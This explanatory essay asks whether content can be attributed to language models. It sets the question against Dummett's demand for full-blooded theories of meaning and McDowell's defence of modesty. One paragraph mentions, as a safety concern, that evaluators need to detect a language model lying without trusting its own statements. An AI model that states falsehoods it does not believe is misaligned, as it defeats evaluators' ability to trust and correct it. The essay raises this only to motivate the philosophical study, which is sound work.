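# Can content be attributed to a language model without relying on its own linguistic competence?

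## What it means to attribute content to a language model

A language model is a computer program that has learned from a large body of text to predict how a text will continue. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are built on language models. People who use these systems, and many who study them, say that a model knows a fact, misunderstood a question or believes something false, just as they would say of a person. When they do, they attribute content to the model. The content of a state or sentence is what it is about or what it says, and this is what allows it to be true or false, accurate or inaccurate. Philosophers have disputed since the middle of the twentieth century what justifies attributing content to human speakers, whose words an interpreter can compare with what they see and do. The question is harder for language models because nearly all the evidence an observer has is text.

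### Three claims about one completion

Suppose someone types "The capital of France is" and the model continues with "Paris". An observer might say the resulting sentence means that Paris is the capital of France. The observer might also say that the model has the concept CAPITAL (capital letters mark a concept rather than a word or a thing), or that the model believes Paris is the capital of France.

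Some of these claims can be true when others are false. A phrasebook may contain the sentence "Paris is the capital of France", with its usual English meaning, yet nobody credits the phrasebook with concepts or beliefs. A schoolchild may have the concept CAPITAL but believe that the capital of France is Lyon. The only firm link, on the common view that a proposition has concepts as its parts, is that anyone who believes that Paris is the capital of France must have the concepts that make up that thought.

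A concept is a component that can recur in many thoughts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) describes concepts as "the building blocks of thoughts". Many theorists accept the generality constraint, which the philosopher Gareth Evans proposed. In an example from Shea's *Concepts* (2024), someone who has the concepts ANJI, BRYCE and LOVES can think that Anji loves Bryce and also that Bryce loves Anji. By that standard, one correct completion is weak evidence that a model has the concept CAPITAL. The same component would have to occur in thoughts about Lima and Peru, about a country that moves its seat of government, and about whether a capital must be the largest city.

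A wrong answer does not settle the matter either. Shea treats *Paris is the capital of France* as information that a concept gives access to, and uses the word "concept" only for the representation itself. People can store serious errors and still have the concept. A patient who thinks that arthritis occurs in muscles still has a concept that refers to inflammation of the joints, which is why the patient is mistaken rather than talking about something else.

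A belief is the attitude of taking a proposition to be true, and beliefs combine with desires to produce action. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) argues that identifying the concepts active in a system is not enough to interpret it. A system in which the concepts KILL and HUMANS are active might be representing *Kill humans* or *Don't kill humans*, and even a complete proposition might be something the system believes, has as a goal or merely supposes. He also separates occurrent attitudes, which are active at a given moment, from dispositional ones, such as a sleeping person's belief that Paris is the capital of France. On Chalmers's account, a neural network's activations for a particular input would encode occurrent attitudes, and its weights would encode dispositional ones.

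Any content needs a vehicle, the physical or computational item that carries it, such as a written word or a pattern of numbers inside a network. The blog post *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* gives the example of a map, whose lines are vehicles and whose content is the territory. Different vehicles can have the same content, as "Paris is the capital of France" and "Paris est la capitale de la France" do. Neural network researchers easily lose this distinction, and the post collects passages from well-known papers in which "feature" sometimes means a part of the network and sometimes the property of the world that this part detects. Finding the content of a representation, such as whether it represents dogs or only fluffy-looking things, may call for different methods from finding its vehicle, the units or layers that carry that content.

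Linguistic competence is the ability to use and understand the expressions of a language, not merely to produce its strings. Ned Block imagined a machine that holds an intelligent conversation by looking up every input in a giant database of possible exchanges. His example shows that a system could, in principle, produce fluent language without understanding it. Millière and Buckner (2026) discuss the example in *The Philosophy of Language Models* and say that real language models are not such machines, since they produce sentences absent from their training text and have a limited capacity to memorise.

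*Talking About Large Language Models* (Shanahan, 2022) gives an example close to the Paris one. Shanahan argues that knowing that "Burundi" probably comes after "The country to the south of Rwanda is" does not amount to knowing where Burundi lies. He compares it to knowing that "little" follows "Twinkle, twinkle", since there is no such thing as knowing that twinkle twinkle little. A person who answers the question about Burundi also understands that someone asked it, intends to inform the asker, and could look up the answer if the asker doubted it.

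### How a language model arrives at "Paris"

The model first splits the text into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and assigns each token a list of numbers. These lists pass through a series of layers. At each layer a mechanism called attention updates the list at one position with information from other positions, giving more weight to those that matter in the context, so that the numbers at "is" come to depend on "capital" and "France". The list that a layer computes for a given position is an activation. At the end of the process the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, given all the tokens before it:

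P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)

Given the text "The capital of France is", a capable model puts most of the probability for the next token on "Paris". A surrounding program picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The program repeats these steps to produce longer answers.

Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine what the layers do to their input. In pre-training, an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the error in predicting the next token across a corpus that often contains trillions of words. The resulting base model continues texts plausibly but does not reliably answer questions. Given "What is the capital of France?", it may well continue with another quiz question. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers train it on examples of prompts with good responses, and then on human rankings of its answers, to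 make helpful, honest and harmless answers more likely.

*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) argues that, because language models learn only to predict tokens, any implicit beliefs they had would be about statistical correlations between tokens. The paper contrasts them with a speaker, Sita, who hears a question about Jackson Heights and NYU, thinks of the neighbourhood and the university, and answers from her beliefs and her desire to be sincere. Millière and Buckner warn against a closely related inference, which they call the redescription fallacy. It moves from the fact that pre-training rewards next-token prediction to the conclusion that a model does nothing else. This inference overlooks post-training and mistakes the training objective for a complete description of the system.

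The warning also counts against the argument about Sita. A description of her neurons would not mention Jackson Heights either, and nobody concludes from this that she has no thoughts about it. But rebutting an argument against content does not give us a reason to attribute content to a model. Millière and Buckner therefore hold that analyzing training conditions is often not enough, and that disputes about what models can do require empirical study of trained models.

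"The model" can refer to several things. Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, uses "language model" in a strict sense, to mean only the function that takes a sequence of tokens and returns probabilities for the next one. He finds it misleading to say that anything so passive has beliefs. In his view, the word "belief" becomes more apt as engineers embed the function in larger systems, first a conversational program, then one that takes in images, retrieves web pages or runs code, and finally one that controls a robot or a simulated body. His standard for comparison is a person who can go and see whether a pot is full of water, and who then speaks and acts accordingly. An attribution should therefore specify whether its target model, the model to which someone attributes content, is the bare function, the assistant, or the assistant partway through a particular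 conversation.

### Behavioural and mechanistic methods

Behavioural methods attribute content to a model using only its inputs and outputs, while mechanistic methods rely on its internal states and their causal roles. One mechanistic method is to train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict from the model's activations whether an input sentence is true.

Smolin and Wilder (2026) give a detailed example of the behavioural approach in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They chose three settings: deciding whether to test a patient for chronic kidney disease, finding the werewolf in transcripts of a game of hidden roles, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. For each of 500 cases per setting, they asked the target model for 16 different outputs, including probability judgements, decisions and bets. They then fitted a statistical model in which a single hidden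 number for each case accounts for all the answers, and they interpret this number as the target model's degree of belief. If the interpretation is useful, a number inferred from some of the answers should predict the others.

For highly capable models, the predictions reached a concordance index of 0.8 to 0.95. This index measures how often the predictions rank the actual responses in the right order, and guessing scores 0.5. Less capable models did much worse. Smolin and Wilder also let models reason for a while, split the reasoning into separate continuations, and compared the beliefs they inferred. Beliefs changed meaningfully during deliberation, which is a reason to distinguish what one running instance believes from what the base model believes.

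Mechanistic research is not comparably independent of behaviour. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) call a sharp opposition between mechanistic and behavioural approaches misleading at best in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*. Researchers often find out what an internal component does by altering it and observing how the output changes, and a language model's output is usually more text.

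### Which contents, and why those

An observer can use either method to list a model's contents without explaining what makes the list correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Meaning* draws this distinction for languages. A semantic theory specifies what the expressions of a language mean, while a metasemantic, or foundational, theory explains which facts about a person or group give the expressions those meanings. In Chalmers's example, it is a semantic claim that "+" means addition, and a metasemantic claim that it does so because of how a community uses it. The entry compares this to the study of table manners, where an anthropologist may record which acts count as rude in a certain group, or ask how acts can come to be rude in any group.

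The same two questions arise for states inside a network. Williams and colleagues ask what makes a given state represent cats rather than dogs or cat-shaped things. In the Paris example, a researcher might correctly pair a pattern of activations with the content CAPITAL without knowing why the pattern has that content. The reason could be what causes the pattern, how it affects the model's output, or only that an English-speaking researcher found the label convenient. In that last case, the content would be the researcher's and not the model's.

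### When the evidence is itself language

The answer matters in practice to safety researchers, who want to know what a system takes to be true and what it aims at. Chalmers points out that it matters a great deal whether a system believes that a war has broken out or has a war as its goal. Lying is an even harder case because, on the usual definition, as Williams and colleagues explain, a liar makes a false statement without believing it. An evaluator who wants to catch a model lying therefore needs a way to find out what the model believes without simply trusting what it says.

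It is hard to attribute content to a language model without relying on its linguistic competence. When an infant reaches for a toy or a dog goes to its empty bowl, an observer can start from that behavior without interpreting any words. A language model's prompts and outputs are mostly sentences, and researchers commonly label its activations by the sentences that produced them. Images and tools provide more kinds of evidence, but much of what a model does with them is still observed as words.

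An observer who sees "Paris" on the screen reads it as the name of a city. That reading relies on the observer's own knowledge of English, which every interpreter needs, and it is harmless as long as the claim is only about what the text means in English. But the observer assumes the linguistic competence that the attribution was meant to explain if they treat "Paris" as a word the model itself uses and understands, and then cite the model's correct use of it as evidence that the model has the relevant concepts.

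Good statistics do not remove the assumption. Smolin and Wilder's hidden number predicts a model's responses regardless of how anyone interprets it. It counts as a degree of belief that a patient has kidney disease because the prompts and answers, read as English, are about kidney disease. This does not undermine their own question, which is whether talk of belief helps an observer predict what a model will do. They explicitly leave aside whether belief consists in such predictability. Answering that further question requires saying how much understanding the interpretation assumed.

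The philosopher Michael Dummett made a demand of this kind for human languages. He held that a theory of meaning should explain the concepts that words express without presupposing a speaker who already has them. He was writing about people, so we need a separate argument to show that his demand also applies to interpreting a machine.

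## Dummett's demand that a theory of meaning explain concepts

Michael Dummett, a British philosopher of language, logic and mathematics, set out this demand in his 1975 essay *What is a Theory of Meaning? (I)*. He used "theory of meaning" to mean a detailed theory of one language that gives the meanings of all its words and sentences. He asked how much such a theory may take for granted about the language's speakers.

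### Modest and full-blooded theories

Dummett called a theory of meaning modest if it only aims to interpret a language for someone who already has the concepts its words express. A full-blooded theory aims "actually to explain the concepts expressed by primitive terms of the language" (quoted in Özaltun 2022, *Should We Be Modest?*), where primitive terms are those the theory does not define using others.

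*In defence of modesty* (McDowell, 1987) places the concepts Dummett had in mind in what the logician Gottlob Frege called sense, as opposed to reference. A name's reference is the thing it stands for, and its sense is the way it presents that thing. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Michael Dummett (1925—2011)* repeats Frege's example of "the morning star" and "the evening star". People had to discover that these names stand for the same object, because each presents it differently. A list pairing each word with the thing it stands for would therefore leave out what Dummett wanted a theory of meaning to explain.

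Dummett's 1975 wording gave the impression that someone without the concept RED should be able to acquire it by reading a full-blooded theory. He later called such a demand "obviously exorbitant". In *The Logical Basis of Metaphysics* (1991), he asked instead that the theory make explicit what a speaker's grasp of each concept consists in. In *Is the "Bottom-Up" Approach from the Theory of Meaning to Metaphysics Possible?* (1996), Gaifman notes the correction and illustrates the revised demand with the word "red".

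On one account, a speaker understands "red" if she grasps the concept RED and knows that the word applies to whatever falls under it. This account is plainly modest. An account on which she knows that "red" applies to red things and to nothing else is also modest, because nobody can know this without having the concept. A full-blooded account describes what she does. In standard lighting, she accepts "this is red" when the object is red and rejects it when the object is not. The theorist and the reader both use the concept RED to understand this description, but neither has assumed that the speaker already has it.

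### Why a translation manual is modest

The American philosopher W. V. Quine wrote about translation manuals, which pair the sentences of one language with those of another. An English speaker can learn what French sentences mean from a French-to-English manual, but someone who knows neither language learns only which strings go with which.

In a 1978 lecture in Stockholm, *What Do I Know When I Know a Language?* (translated into French by Fabrice Pataut as *Que connaît-on lorsqu'on connaît un langage?*, 2009), Dummett explained what is missing. We can explain a person's command of a second language by saying that she can translate it into her mother tongue, which she understands. This explanation is not circular, because translating does not by itself require understanding. Dummett thought that a person, or a very skilfully programmed computer, could in principle translate between two languages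 without understanding either. But for the same reason, a translation manual provides only half of the explanation. It doesn't explain what her understanding of her mother tongue consists in.

### A truth theory and the name "Moses"

Donald Davidson, another American philosopher, wanted a theory that did not rely on the command of a second language. As Ludwig (2018) describes it in *Truth-theoretic Semantics and Its Limits*, Davidson's proposal approaches meaning indirectly, by way of truth. He wanted to show how knowledge of a suitable truth theory with a finite number of axioms could enable someone to interpret any sentence of a language. A truth theory is a set of axioms from which one can derive, for every sentence, the condition under which it is true. Three axioms are enough for a very small example:

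(a) "Moses" denotes Moses.

(b) "slept" is true of an object if and only if that object slept.

(c) A sentence made up of a name followed by a verb is true if and only if the verb is true of the object the name denotes.

By (c), the sentence "Moses slept" is true if and only if "slept" is true of the object that "Moses" denotes. By (a), that object is Moses. By (b), "slept" is true of Moses if and only if Moses slept. So:

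"Moses slept" is true if and only if Moses slept.

Adding the axiom that "A and B" is true if and only if A is true and B is true extends the theory to sentences of any length. The results look trivial because the theory is in English and about English. A theory of French written in English would have results of the same form, but they would be informative.

Özaltun uses the first axiom to present Dummett's objection. Someone who has never heard the name "Moses" can still see that "'Moses' denotes Moses" is true, since the same name appears first in quotation marks and then without them. All she learns about Moses is that Moses bears that name, and Moses might be a person or a boat. She knows that the sentence is true, but she does not know what it states, and she could not use the name to talk about anyone in particular.

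Davidson then has two options. If speakers need only know that the axioms are true, their knowledge is too slight to explain how they use the language. If they must know what the axioms state, they must already have the concepts that the primitive terms express, so the theory is modest after all. It assumes less than the translation manual, which requires command of an entire language, but it still assumes the grasp of concepts that Dummett wanted explained.

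Davidson hoped to fill this gap through radical interpretation, in which an interpreter tests the theory against the sentences that speakers hold true. Dummett doubted that such evidence would settle what their words mean. By 1991, according to Gaifman, Dummett had come to allow that the theory could count as full-blooded if it included the evidence about what speakers hold true. The charge of modesty therefore applies to the axioms alone, but less clearly to Davidson's account as a whole.

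### The case against every modest theory

Dummett did not only find fault with the modest theories that other philosophers had offered. He held that no modest theory could be satisfactory. His reasoning, which is spread over the 1975 essay and the lecture, comes to this:

1. A theory of meaning is a theory of understanding, so it must explain what a speaker's understanding of the language consists in.
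2. Thought is available for philosophical study only through the language that expresses it.
3. A modest theory takes for granted that speakers have the thoughts and concepts that the language expresses.
4. Anyone who takes this for granted must accept the code conception, the view that speakers first have thoughts and then put them into words.
5. The code conception does not explain what understanding a language consists in.

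It follows that a theory of meaning must be full-blooded.

To support the link between meaning and understanding, Dummett describes two people in conversation. At first sight, they only take turns making sounds, yet they are making claims, asking questions and arguing. The natural explanation is that both know the language. An opponent may reply that we say what makes chess the game it is by stating its rules, without asking what it is for a player to know them.

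Dummett replies with the example of a Martian who watches people play a game without realising that they are rational. The Martian might learn to predict every move, and would then know far more than a player needs, but it would have no notion of a legal move, or of winning and losing. To find the rules, an observer has to distinguish the regularities that guide the players from the others in their behaviour, which requires considering what the players know.

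Gaifman thinks one can accept this and still resist the demand. Understanding could be a theoretical notion like those of the sciences, and a speaker's skill could be evidence of understanding without being what it consists in. Dummett rejected the comparison with science because he thought a theory of meaning must also explain what it is for an individual to understand a particular utterance. Gaifman answers that philosophers can clarify a notion by relating it to others, without reducing it to anything. If he is right, a theory of meaning can be about understanding without giving a reductive account of what understanding consists in.

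### Thought without language

The claim that thought is available only through language seems to conflict with our ordinary experience with infants and animals. For example, a dog that waits at the door seems to expect its owner.

Dummett did not deny this. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him as holding that a philosophical account of thought can come from an account of language, and that a comprehensive one can come only from there. The word "comprehensive" allows for simple thoughts without language. In the lecture, Dummett uses two examples from earlier philosophers to show how limited such thoughts are. Wittgenstein remarked that a dog can expect its master home but cannot expect him home next week, because nothing the dog could do would show that expectation. Frege granted that a dog notices whether one dog or several are attacking it, but he doubted that the dog is aware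 of anything in common between being bitten by one larger dog and chasing one cat. Without such awareness, it does not have the concept ONE.

These examples make it plausible that some thoughts need language, but they don't show that all thoughts do. The dog at the door is a counterexample to that stronger claim. Özaltun reads Dummett as making a methodological claim, that philosophers should study thought through language because language is its most immediate conscious representation, whichever came first. On that reading, thought in infants and animals doesn't undermine the argument. Dummett himself thought it a considerable mistake to treat the claim that thinking needs language as the main objection to the code conception.

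### The code conception

On the code conception, speakers turn concepts into words and thoughts into sentences, and hearers decode them. Dummett compares this to a telephone, which converts a voice into a signal and back at the other end. On this view, people need language only because they lack telepathy. Dummett credits Frege with being the first to clearly reject the code conception.

One of Frege's reasons concerned communication. Suppose that my understanding you depends on your words setting off the same inner processes in me that prompted you to speak. Then it is only a hypothesis that we understand each other. If nobody could establish it conclusively, communication would rest on faith, since you might have meant something different by your words. If we could establish it, by asking you to explain yourself or by looking at how you use the words elsewhere, then your use of the words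 would show what you mean, and the hypothesis about inner processes would be superfluous.

It is less obvious that a modest theory depends on the code conception. A theory can assume that people have the concept CAPITAL without holding that they have it first and encode it afterwards. On Özaltun's reading, Dummett argues that if we need the thought to explain the meaning of the sentence, then the meaning is not open to view in what speakers do, and the hearer must work back from the words to something behind them. McDowell replied that this follows only if thoughts are hidden behind words in the first place, and this inference is the least secure step in Dummett's argument.

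Dummett's main objection to the code conception is that it models a mother tongue on a second language. We know what it is for a speaker to associate a French word with an English one, namely that the speaker says or writes one when asked to translate the other. A speaker can't do the same with a word and a concept, because a concept can be spoken or written down only in words. Nor would it help if the word brought a mental image to mind, since we would still have to explain what makes the image represent that concept, just as we did for the word.

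Dummett was writing about mental images, but the argument does not depend on what the intermediate item is made of. Although he did not discuss language models, the same question arises if the item is a pattern of activations that appears whenever a model processes the word "capital".

### The child who can sort squares

Suppose that a child who has not yet learned the word "square" puts square tiles in one box and all other tiles in another. The example is Dummett's, but he does not specify who the person is, and Özaltun makes her a child. Having the concept SQUARE requires at least the ability to tell square things from others, and a person shows this ability by treating them differently. By that measure, the child has at least a simple form of the concept before she has the word. This is the most favourable case for the code conception, since the child already has a concept for the word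 to encode.

Now she learns the word "square". We can explain what it is for her to associate the word with the concept she already has only by saying that she calls square things "square" and doesn't apply the word to other things. That describes how she uses the word, and this use would show that she grasped the concept even if she had never sorted a tile. Her earlier grasp of the concept therefore does not help explain what her understanding of the word consists in. Dummett concludes that it no longer matters whether concepts can come before language.

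The sorting may well explain why she learned the word quickly and applies it correctly to new shapes, and Dummett can accept this. *Conocimiento práctico y conocimiento del lenguaje* (2017), a journal's reprint of an earlier, Spanish version of the lecture, distinguishes how people come to attach senses to their words from what it is for the words to have those senses. Dummett leaves the first question to experimental psychologists. Someone who defends prior concepts only as part of an account of how children learn to speak therefore doesn't disagree with him.

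SQUARE is also a convenient choice because a single sentence can describe the correct use of the word. A full-blooded theory needs such a description for every primitive term in the language.

### What a speaker must know, and what knowing it consists in

At the end of the 1975 essay, Dummett says that a theory of meaning must give an explicit account of what anyone has to know in order to know the meaning of an expression, and also "of what constitutes having such knowledge". The word "and" shows why he asks for both. A truth theory supplies what the speaker has to know, namely that "A and B" is true if and only if A is true and B is true. Gaifman explains that Dummett would say her knowledge of this consists in accepting "A and B" when, and only when, she is prepared to accept each of the two sentences. He required that understanding be manifest in use, so for each piece of knowledge the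 theory attributes to a speaker, something in her use of the language must show that she has it.

Use includes more than naming what is in view. A person who understands "table" can recognise tables by what people do with them as well as by their shape. Someone who understands "courageous" can recognise a courageous act when she sees it or hears it described in enough detail. Having the concept PRIME NUMBER means being able to test whether a number is prime, for instance by dividing it by each smaller number greater than 1.

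Gaifman defends the idea of a full-blooded theory, but he doubts that abilities of this kind can account for every concept. A speaker can test whether 17 is prime by division, but the same test for 2^(2^100) + 1 might need more symbols than there are elementary particles in the universe. Someone who understands the question whether that number is prime can settle it by the test only "in principle", and Gaifman thinks that this phrase relies on an intuition about finite procedures that no behaviour manifests. Her understanding shows only in whether she reasons correctly about such numbers. Dummett did not think this was enough, because he distinguished mastering a deductive procedure from understanding what the procedure is about.

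The word "or" raises a similar problem. A speaker can accept "A or B" without being prepared to accept either A or B, so "or" can't be explained in the same way as "and". For example, someone who sees a child run across the street in the distance may say that a boy or a girl is running without knowing which. A weaker rule would require only that she know a way to find out in principle. Philosophers who believe that every statement is true or false, whether or not anyone can find out, will object even to that, because they think understanding "or" includes accepting "A or not-A" in every case. Which abilities count as understanding then depends on a metaphysical dispute that Dummett hoped his theory of meaning would resolve. Gaifman concludes that most concepts get their meaning not only from direct dealings with things outside language but also from their connections with other concepts,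 which show in how people talk.

It is also hard to say what kind of knowledge use is supposed to manifest. It cannot be explicit knowledge, which a speaker shows by stating what she knows, because she would have to understand the language in which she stated it. Dummett points out that this would make the explanation circular. It cannot be a mere skill either. A character in a P. G. Wodehouse novel is asked whether he speaks Spanish and answers that he does not know, because he has never tried. The answer would be less absurd if he had been asked about swimming, since a person who falls into the water may find himself making the right movements without knowing what he is doing. A person who found himself uttering Spanish sentences with no idea what they meant would still not know Spanish.

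Dummett therefore settled on implicit knowledge. He imagines someone who learns chess without hearing any of the rules, by having other players correct her every illegal move. She could not state the rules, but would recognise them as correct if she heard them. Likewise, a speaker shows that she knows her language by using it and by being ready to acknowledge a correct statement of the principles she follows.

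In 1975 Dummett had treated the mastery of a language as a purely practical ability, and McDowell objected that this left no place for the speaker's mind. Heck (2006) reports in *Reason and Language* that Dummett in effect conceded the point about his earlier view, and that the idea does not appear in his later work. Dummett still asked for a full-blooded theory, but he now needed a description of use that presents people as speaking for reasons, without assuming that they already grasp the concepts their words express.

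## McDowell's defence of modesty and the replies to it

John McDowell thought that nobody could describe use in the way Dummett now needed. In his 1987 essay *In defence of modesty* and a later one, *Another Plea for Modesty*, he defended modest theories, which take a speaker's concepts for granted. He answered Dummett's charge that such theories rest on the code conception, and he argued that a full-blooded theory leads to behaviourism, which reduces the mental to patterns in outward behaviour.

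### Hearing what someone says

Suppose a colleague says, "The meeting has moved to Tuesday." A listener who knows English learns at once that the meeting has moved. She does not ordinarily notice noises first and then work out which thought they stand for. McDowell thinks Dummett's charge overlooks this, because a theory that mentions the colleague's thought places it behind his words only if the listener hears those words as mere noise.

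Özaltun explains that McDowell compares the idea that listeners receive only noise to sense-datum theories of perception. On those theories, a person who looks at a table is directly aware only of her own sense impressions and has to infer that there is a table.

Smith, in *Speech Sounds and the Direct Meeting of Minds*, describes two places where a theorist who accepts the corresponding idea about speech can look for meaning. Quine looked in the sounds themselves and the circumstances that lead speakers to assent to or dissent from them. This gives a much cruder notion of meaning than the one listeners rely on. The other place is the speaker's mind, but then every listener has to guess at the meaning. McDowell rejects the assumption that leads to this choice. He holds that "the senses of utterances are not hidden behind them, but lie open to view". On his account, a modest theory can mention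 what speakers think without turning understanding into guesswork.

In *Wittgenstein on following a rule*, McDowell (1984) says that a listener needs command of the language to be in direct contact with what someone means. A visitor who knows no English hears the remark about the meeting as a stream of sound. McDowell admits that command of a language may look like a mysterious kind of X-ray vision, but he thinks it looks that way only to someone who still assumes that the surface of speech is nothing but sounds.

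Smith accepts that listeners hear speech as meaningful, but he denies that this experience shows where the meaning is. The philosopher Jerry Fodor explained the same experience by fast, unconscious processes that analyse the sounds, words and grammar of an utterance and make only the result conscious. Smith cites the psychologists William Marslen-Wilson and Lorraine Tyler, who reported that people seem unable to avoid identifying words even when asked to attend only to how the words sound. A listener's brain may therefore be carrying out something like an inference without her being aware of it. In Smith's view, the meanings we hear in other people's words are the ones we ourselves have attached to those words.

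Smith's objection weakens McDowell's picture of meaning as lying on the surface of speech more than it weakens his defence of modesty. The defence requires only that the listener herself can understand the speaker without forming a hypothesis about the speaker's mind. She is not guessing what the speaker means just because her brain processes speech unconsciously, any more than she is guessing that there is a table in front of her because her brain processes what she sees.

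### Why immediate understanding leaves Dummett's question open

In his reply to McDowell's 1987 essay, Dummett agreed that we hear what people say, a concession Heck cites in *Use and Meaning*. This does little to weaken Dummett's position, because he was asking a different question. Özaltun thinks he would still want to know what gives words their contents. Nobody who knows English can hear "Tuesday" separately from its meaning, but the word and its meaning are still two things, and how quickly listeners connect them does not explain the connection.

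Heck develops this reply by separating the question of how listeners find out what words mean from that of what makes the words mean it. These questions are also distinct for perception. Someone can literally see that there is a lamp on the desk. Even if that experience could not have had a different content, we can still ask what gave it the content it has.

McDowell thought that the corresponding question about words has no deep answer. Anyone who understands English can see that "Snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white, so there may seem to be nothing left to explain. Heck replies that someone who asks "Why am I here?" isn't helped by being told that "here" refers to the place where she is speaking. She already knew that, and wanted to know what had brought her there. Similarly, someone who asks why "Snow is white" is true just when snow is white wants to know what the sentence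 has that "Blurg is white" lacks, and why its truth depends on the colour of snow rather than of grass.

McDowell does have an answer, though a thin one. A sentence means that snow is white, roughly, if taking it to mean this helps us make sense of its speakers, including everything else they do and their circumstances. Heck points out that a listener does not normally consider any of this before she understands a stranger. If that were a good objection to Dummett's account of meaning in terms of use, it would be an equally good objection to McDowell's. McDowell can therefore appeal to the experience of hearing what people say to answer one of Dummett's objections to modest theories, but he needs his second argument to give us a reason to abandon full-blooded ones.

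### Speech without any mention of content

Anyone who explains meaning by use has to say what use is, and Heck sets out why McDowell finds this difficult. If the theorist says that people use "Snow is white" to say that snow is white, the account is true but trivial, because the description already includes the sentence's meaning. If the theorist describes only which noises people make and when, the account leaves out the speakers' reasons and becomes behaviourist.

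In *Reason and Language*, Heck adapts an example from the philosopher Paul Grice to show what the second description leaves out. A professor, writing a reference for a student who has applied to graduate school, says only that the student is punctual and has excellent penmanship. The admissions committee concludes that the professor has a low opinion of the student. Heck observes that they reach this conclusion by asking why he said that and nothing more useful. They can ask this only because they take him to have deliberately said that the student is punctual. Someone who had a complete record of the ink marks, but no idea what they meant, would have nothing to be puzzled about.

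Özaltun finds a weaker and a stronger claim in McDowell's argument. The weaker claim is that we recognise speech as rational when we describe it by its content, and that nobody has produced another kind of description that lets us do so. McDowell can support this claim by examining the candidates one at a time, but a single successful candidate would refute it. Özaltun thinks McDowell has at least shifted the burden of proof to anyone who wants a full-blooded theory, who must now produce such a description.

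The stronger claim is that no such description is possible. This would rule out Dummett's project in principle, but to establish it McDowell would need an argument that also covers descriptions nobody has thought of yet. In *Another Plea for Modesty*, he mostly asks why we should expect speech to go on making sense once we give up the terms in which we ordinarily understand it. That is a fair question, but asking it does not show that Dummett could never answer it. Heck calls McDowell's case largely a "how else" argument, which fails once someone finds another way.

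McDowell's 1984 essay comes closer to an argument for the stronger claim. In it he criticises Crispin Wright, who required, much as Dummett did, that we be able to describe the behaviour that shows understanding without relying on the language in question. Suppose that an observer records only a child's sounds and surroundings. The child has said "square" each of the fifty times someone showed her a square tile, and then she says it of an oblong one. The meaning of a word sets a standard for using it correctly, and a record of past performances does not contain that standard. The record can therefore show that she broke her pattern, but not that she made a mistake. McDowell adds that if one person's regularities do not amount to meaning, it is hard to see how matching regularities in several people could.

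This is a serious objection to any account that mentions only sounds and circumstances. It does not obviously apply to an account that attributes beliefs, intentions and reasons to speakers without specifying what their words express.

### Choosing words for a reason

Heck agrees with McDowell that speaking a language is not a purely practical ability, and finds it absurd that someone could express a thought in words without being able to have that thought.

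Dummett feared that admitting this would make thought prior to language. Heck answers by distinguishing two kinds of priority. The first would explain a speaker's understanding of "square" by saying that she already had thoughts about squares. The second requires only that she could already form beliefs and act on reasons. A theorist who accepts only the second can mention belief and intention in describing how she uses the word, without assuming that she already had the concept SQUARE.

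The past tense gives a clearer case, because it is not obvious that children can think about remote times before they learn to talk about them. To explain what "It was raining" means to a speaker, a theorist can rely on the speaker's understanding of "It is raining" and require that her beliefs reflect what she and others assert. Neither condition assumes that she could already think about the past. This approach is harder to apply to her most basic sentences, because there are no simpler ones to rely on. For these sentences, the theorist can describe her as having beliefs and intentions, but must not assume that she could already think the thoughts the sentences express. Heck doubts that anyone can work out such a description in detail.

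*Reason and Language* suggests what such a description might look like. If a speaker says "The meeting begins at 4pm", we can say that she told people when the meeting begins, that she uttered that sentence, or that she moved her tongue in certain ways. She did the first two intentionally, but not the third. As evidence that people utter particular sentences intentionally, Heck notes that they search for the right word, ask what "syzygy" means and discover that they have been misusing "livid". We can imagine beings who communicate without choosing words. One of them would decide to tell his wife that he loves her, and would make a noise without being aware of it. To these beings, communication would feel like telepathy. Human speakers say things by choosing words, so we can say that a woman deliberately uttered the sentence "Snow is white", which is more than we could say of a parrot, without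 saying that she is talking about snow.

Özaltun objects that this description assumes too much for Dummett, who wanted to explain thought by way of language. The woman chose those words because she knows what they mean. Even if the theorist never states their meaning, the explanation of her choice depends on her knowing it, and so on her being able to think. A theory that assumes this ability cannot explain thought in the way Dummett wanted.

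Her objection succeeds against attempts to explain what it is to have any thoughts at all. It has less force against the more limited demand that a theory say, for each concept, what grasping it consists in without assuming that the speaker already grasps it. Heck's use of belief and intention might meet that demand one concept at a time while leaving the general capacity for thought unexplained. Nobody has yet given such an account for the most basic concepts, so McDowell's weaker claim still stands. To establish the stronger claim, he would have to rule such an account out, and he has not done so.

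Some philosophers have looked for a position between Dummett and McDowell. They keep Dummett's requirement that understanding show itself in use, and hold that to credit speakers with knowledge of meaning is to credit them with certain dispositions. This avoids the puzzle of how speakers could know a theory they have never heard stated. But we face the earlier choice again when we specify what speakers are disposed to do. Describing a speaker as disposed to make the sound "square" when she sees square things still doesn't let us say when she has made a mistake. Describing her as disposed to judge that things are square already attributes the concept to her. Between these two is a disposition to accept or reject the sentence "This is square" for a reason, which brings us back to Heck's proposal and Özaltun's objection to it.

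### Martians who sound English

McDowell (1981), in *Anti-realism and the epistemology of understanding*, imagined Martians whose language sounds like English but differs from it in meaning. Suppose their word "salt" means sugar. When a Martian at an English breakfast table asks for "salt", his host hears a request for salt. The host is wrong about what the Martian means, but he can correct his mistake when he sees the Martian push the salt cellar away and reach for the sugar bowl.

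Dummett's argument, as Heck reconstructs it, requires Martians who use every sentence exactly as English speakers do, and would do so in any possible situation, but who mean something different by some of their words. No question or experiment could reveal the difference. If this were possible, Dummett argues, our ordinary evidence about what people mean would never be enough, and communication would rest on faith, as it would on the code conception. He concludes that there can be no such hidden difference, because use determines meaning.

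One way to resist this conclusion, which Heck mentions, is to reply that a difference in meaning always leads to a potential difference in use, even if meaning does not consist in use. The second group of Martians would then be impossible, but Dummett's theory would not follow.

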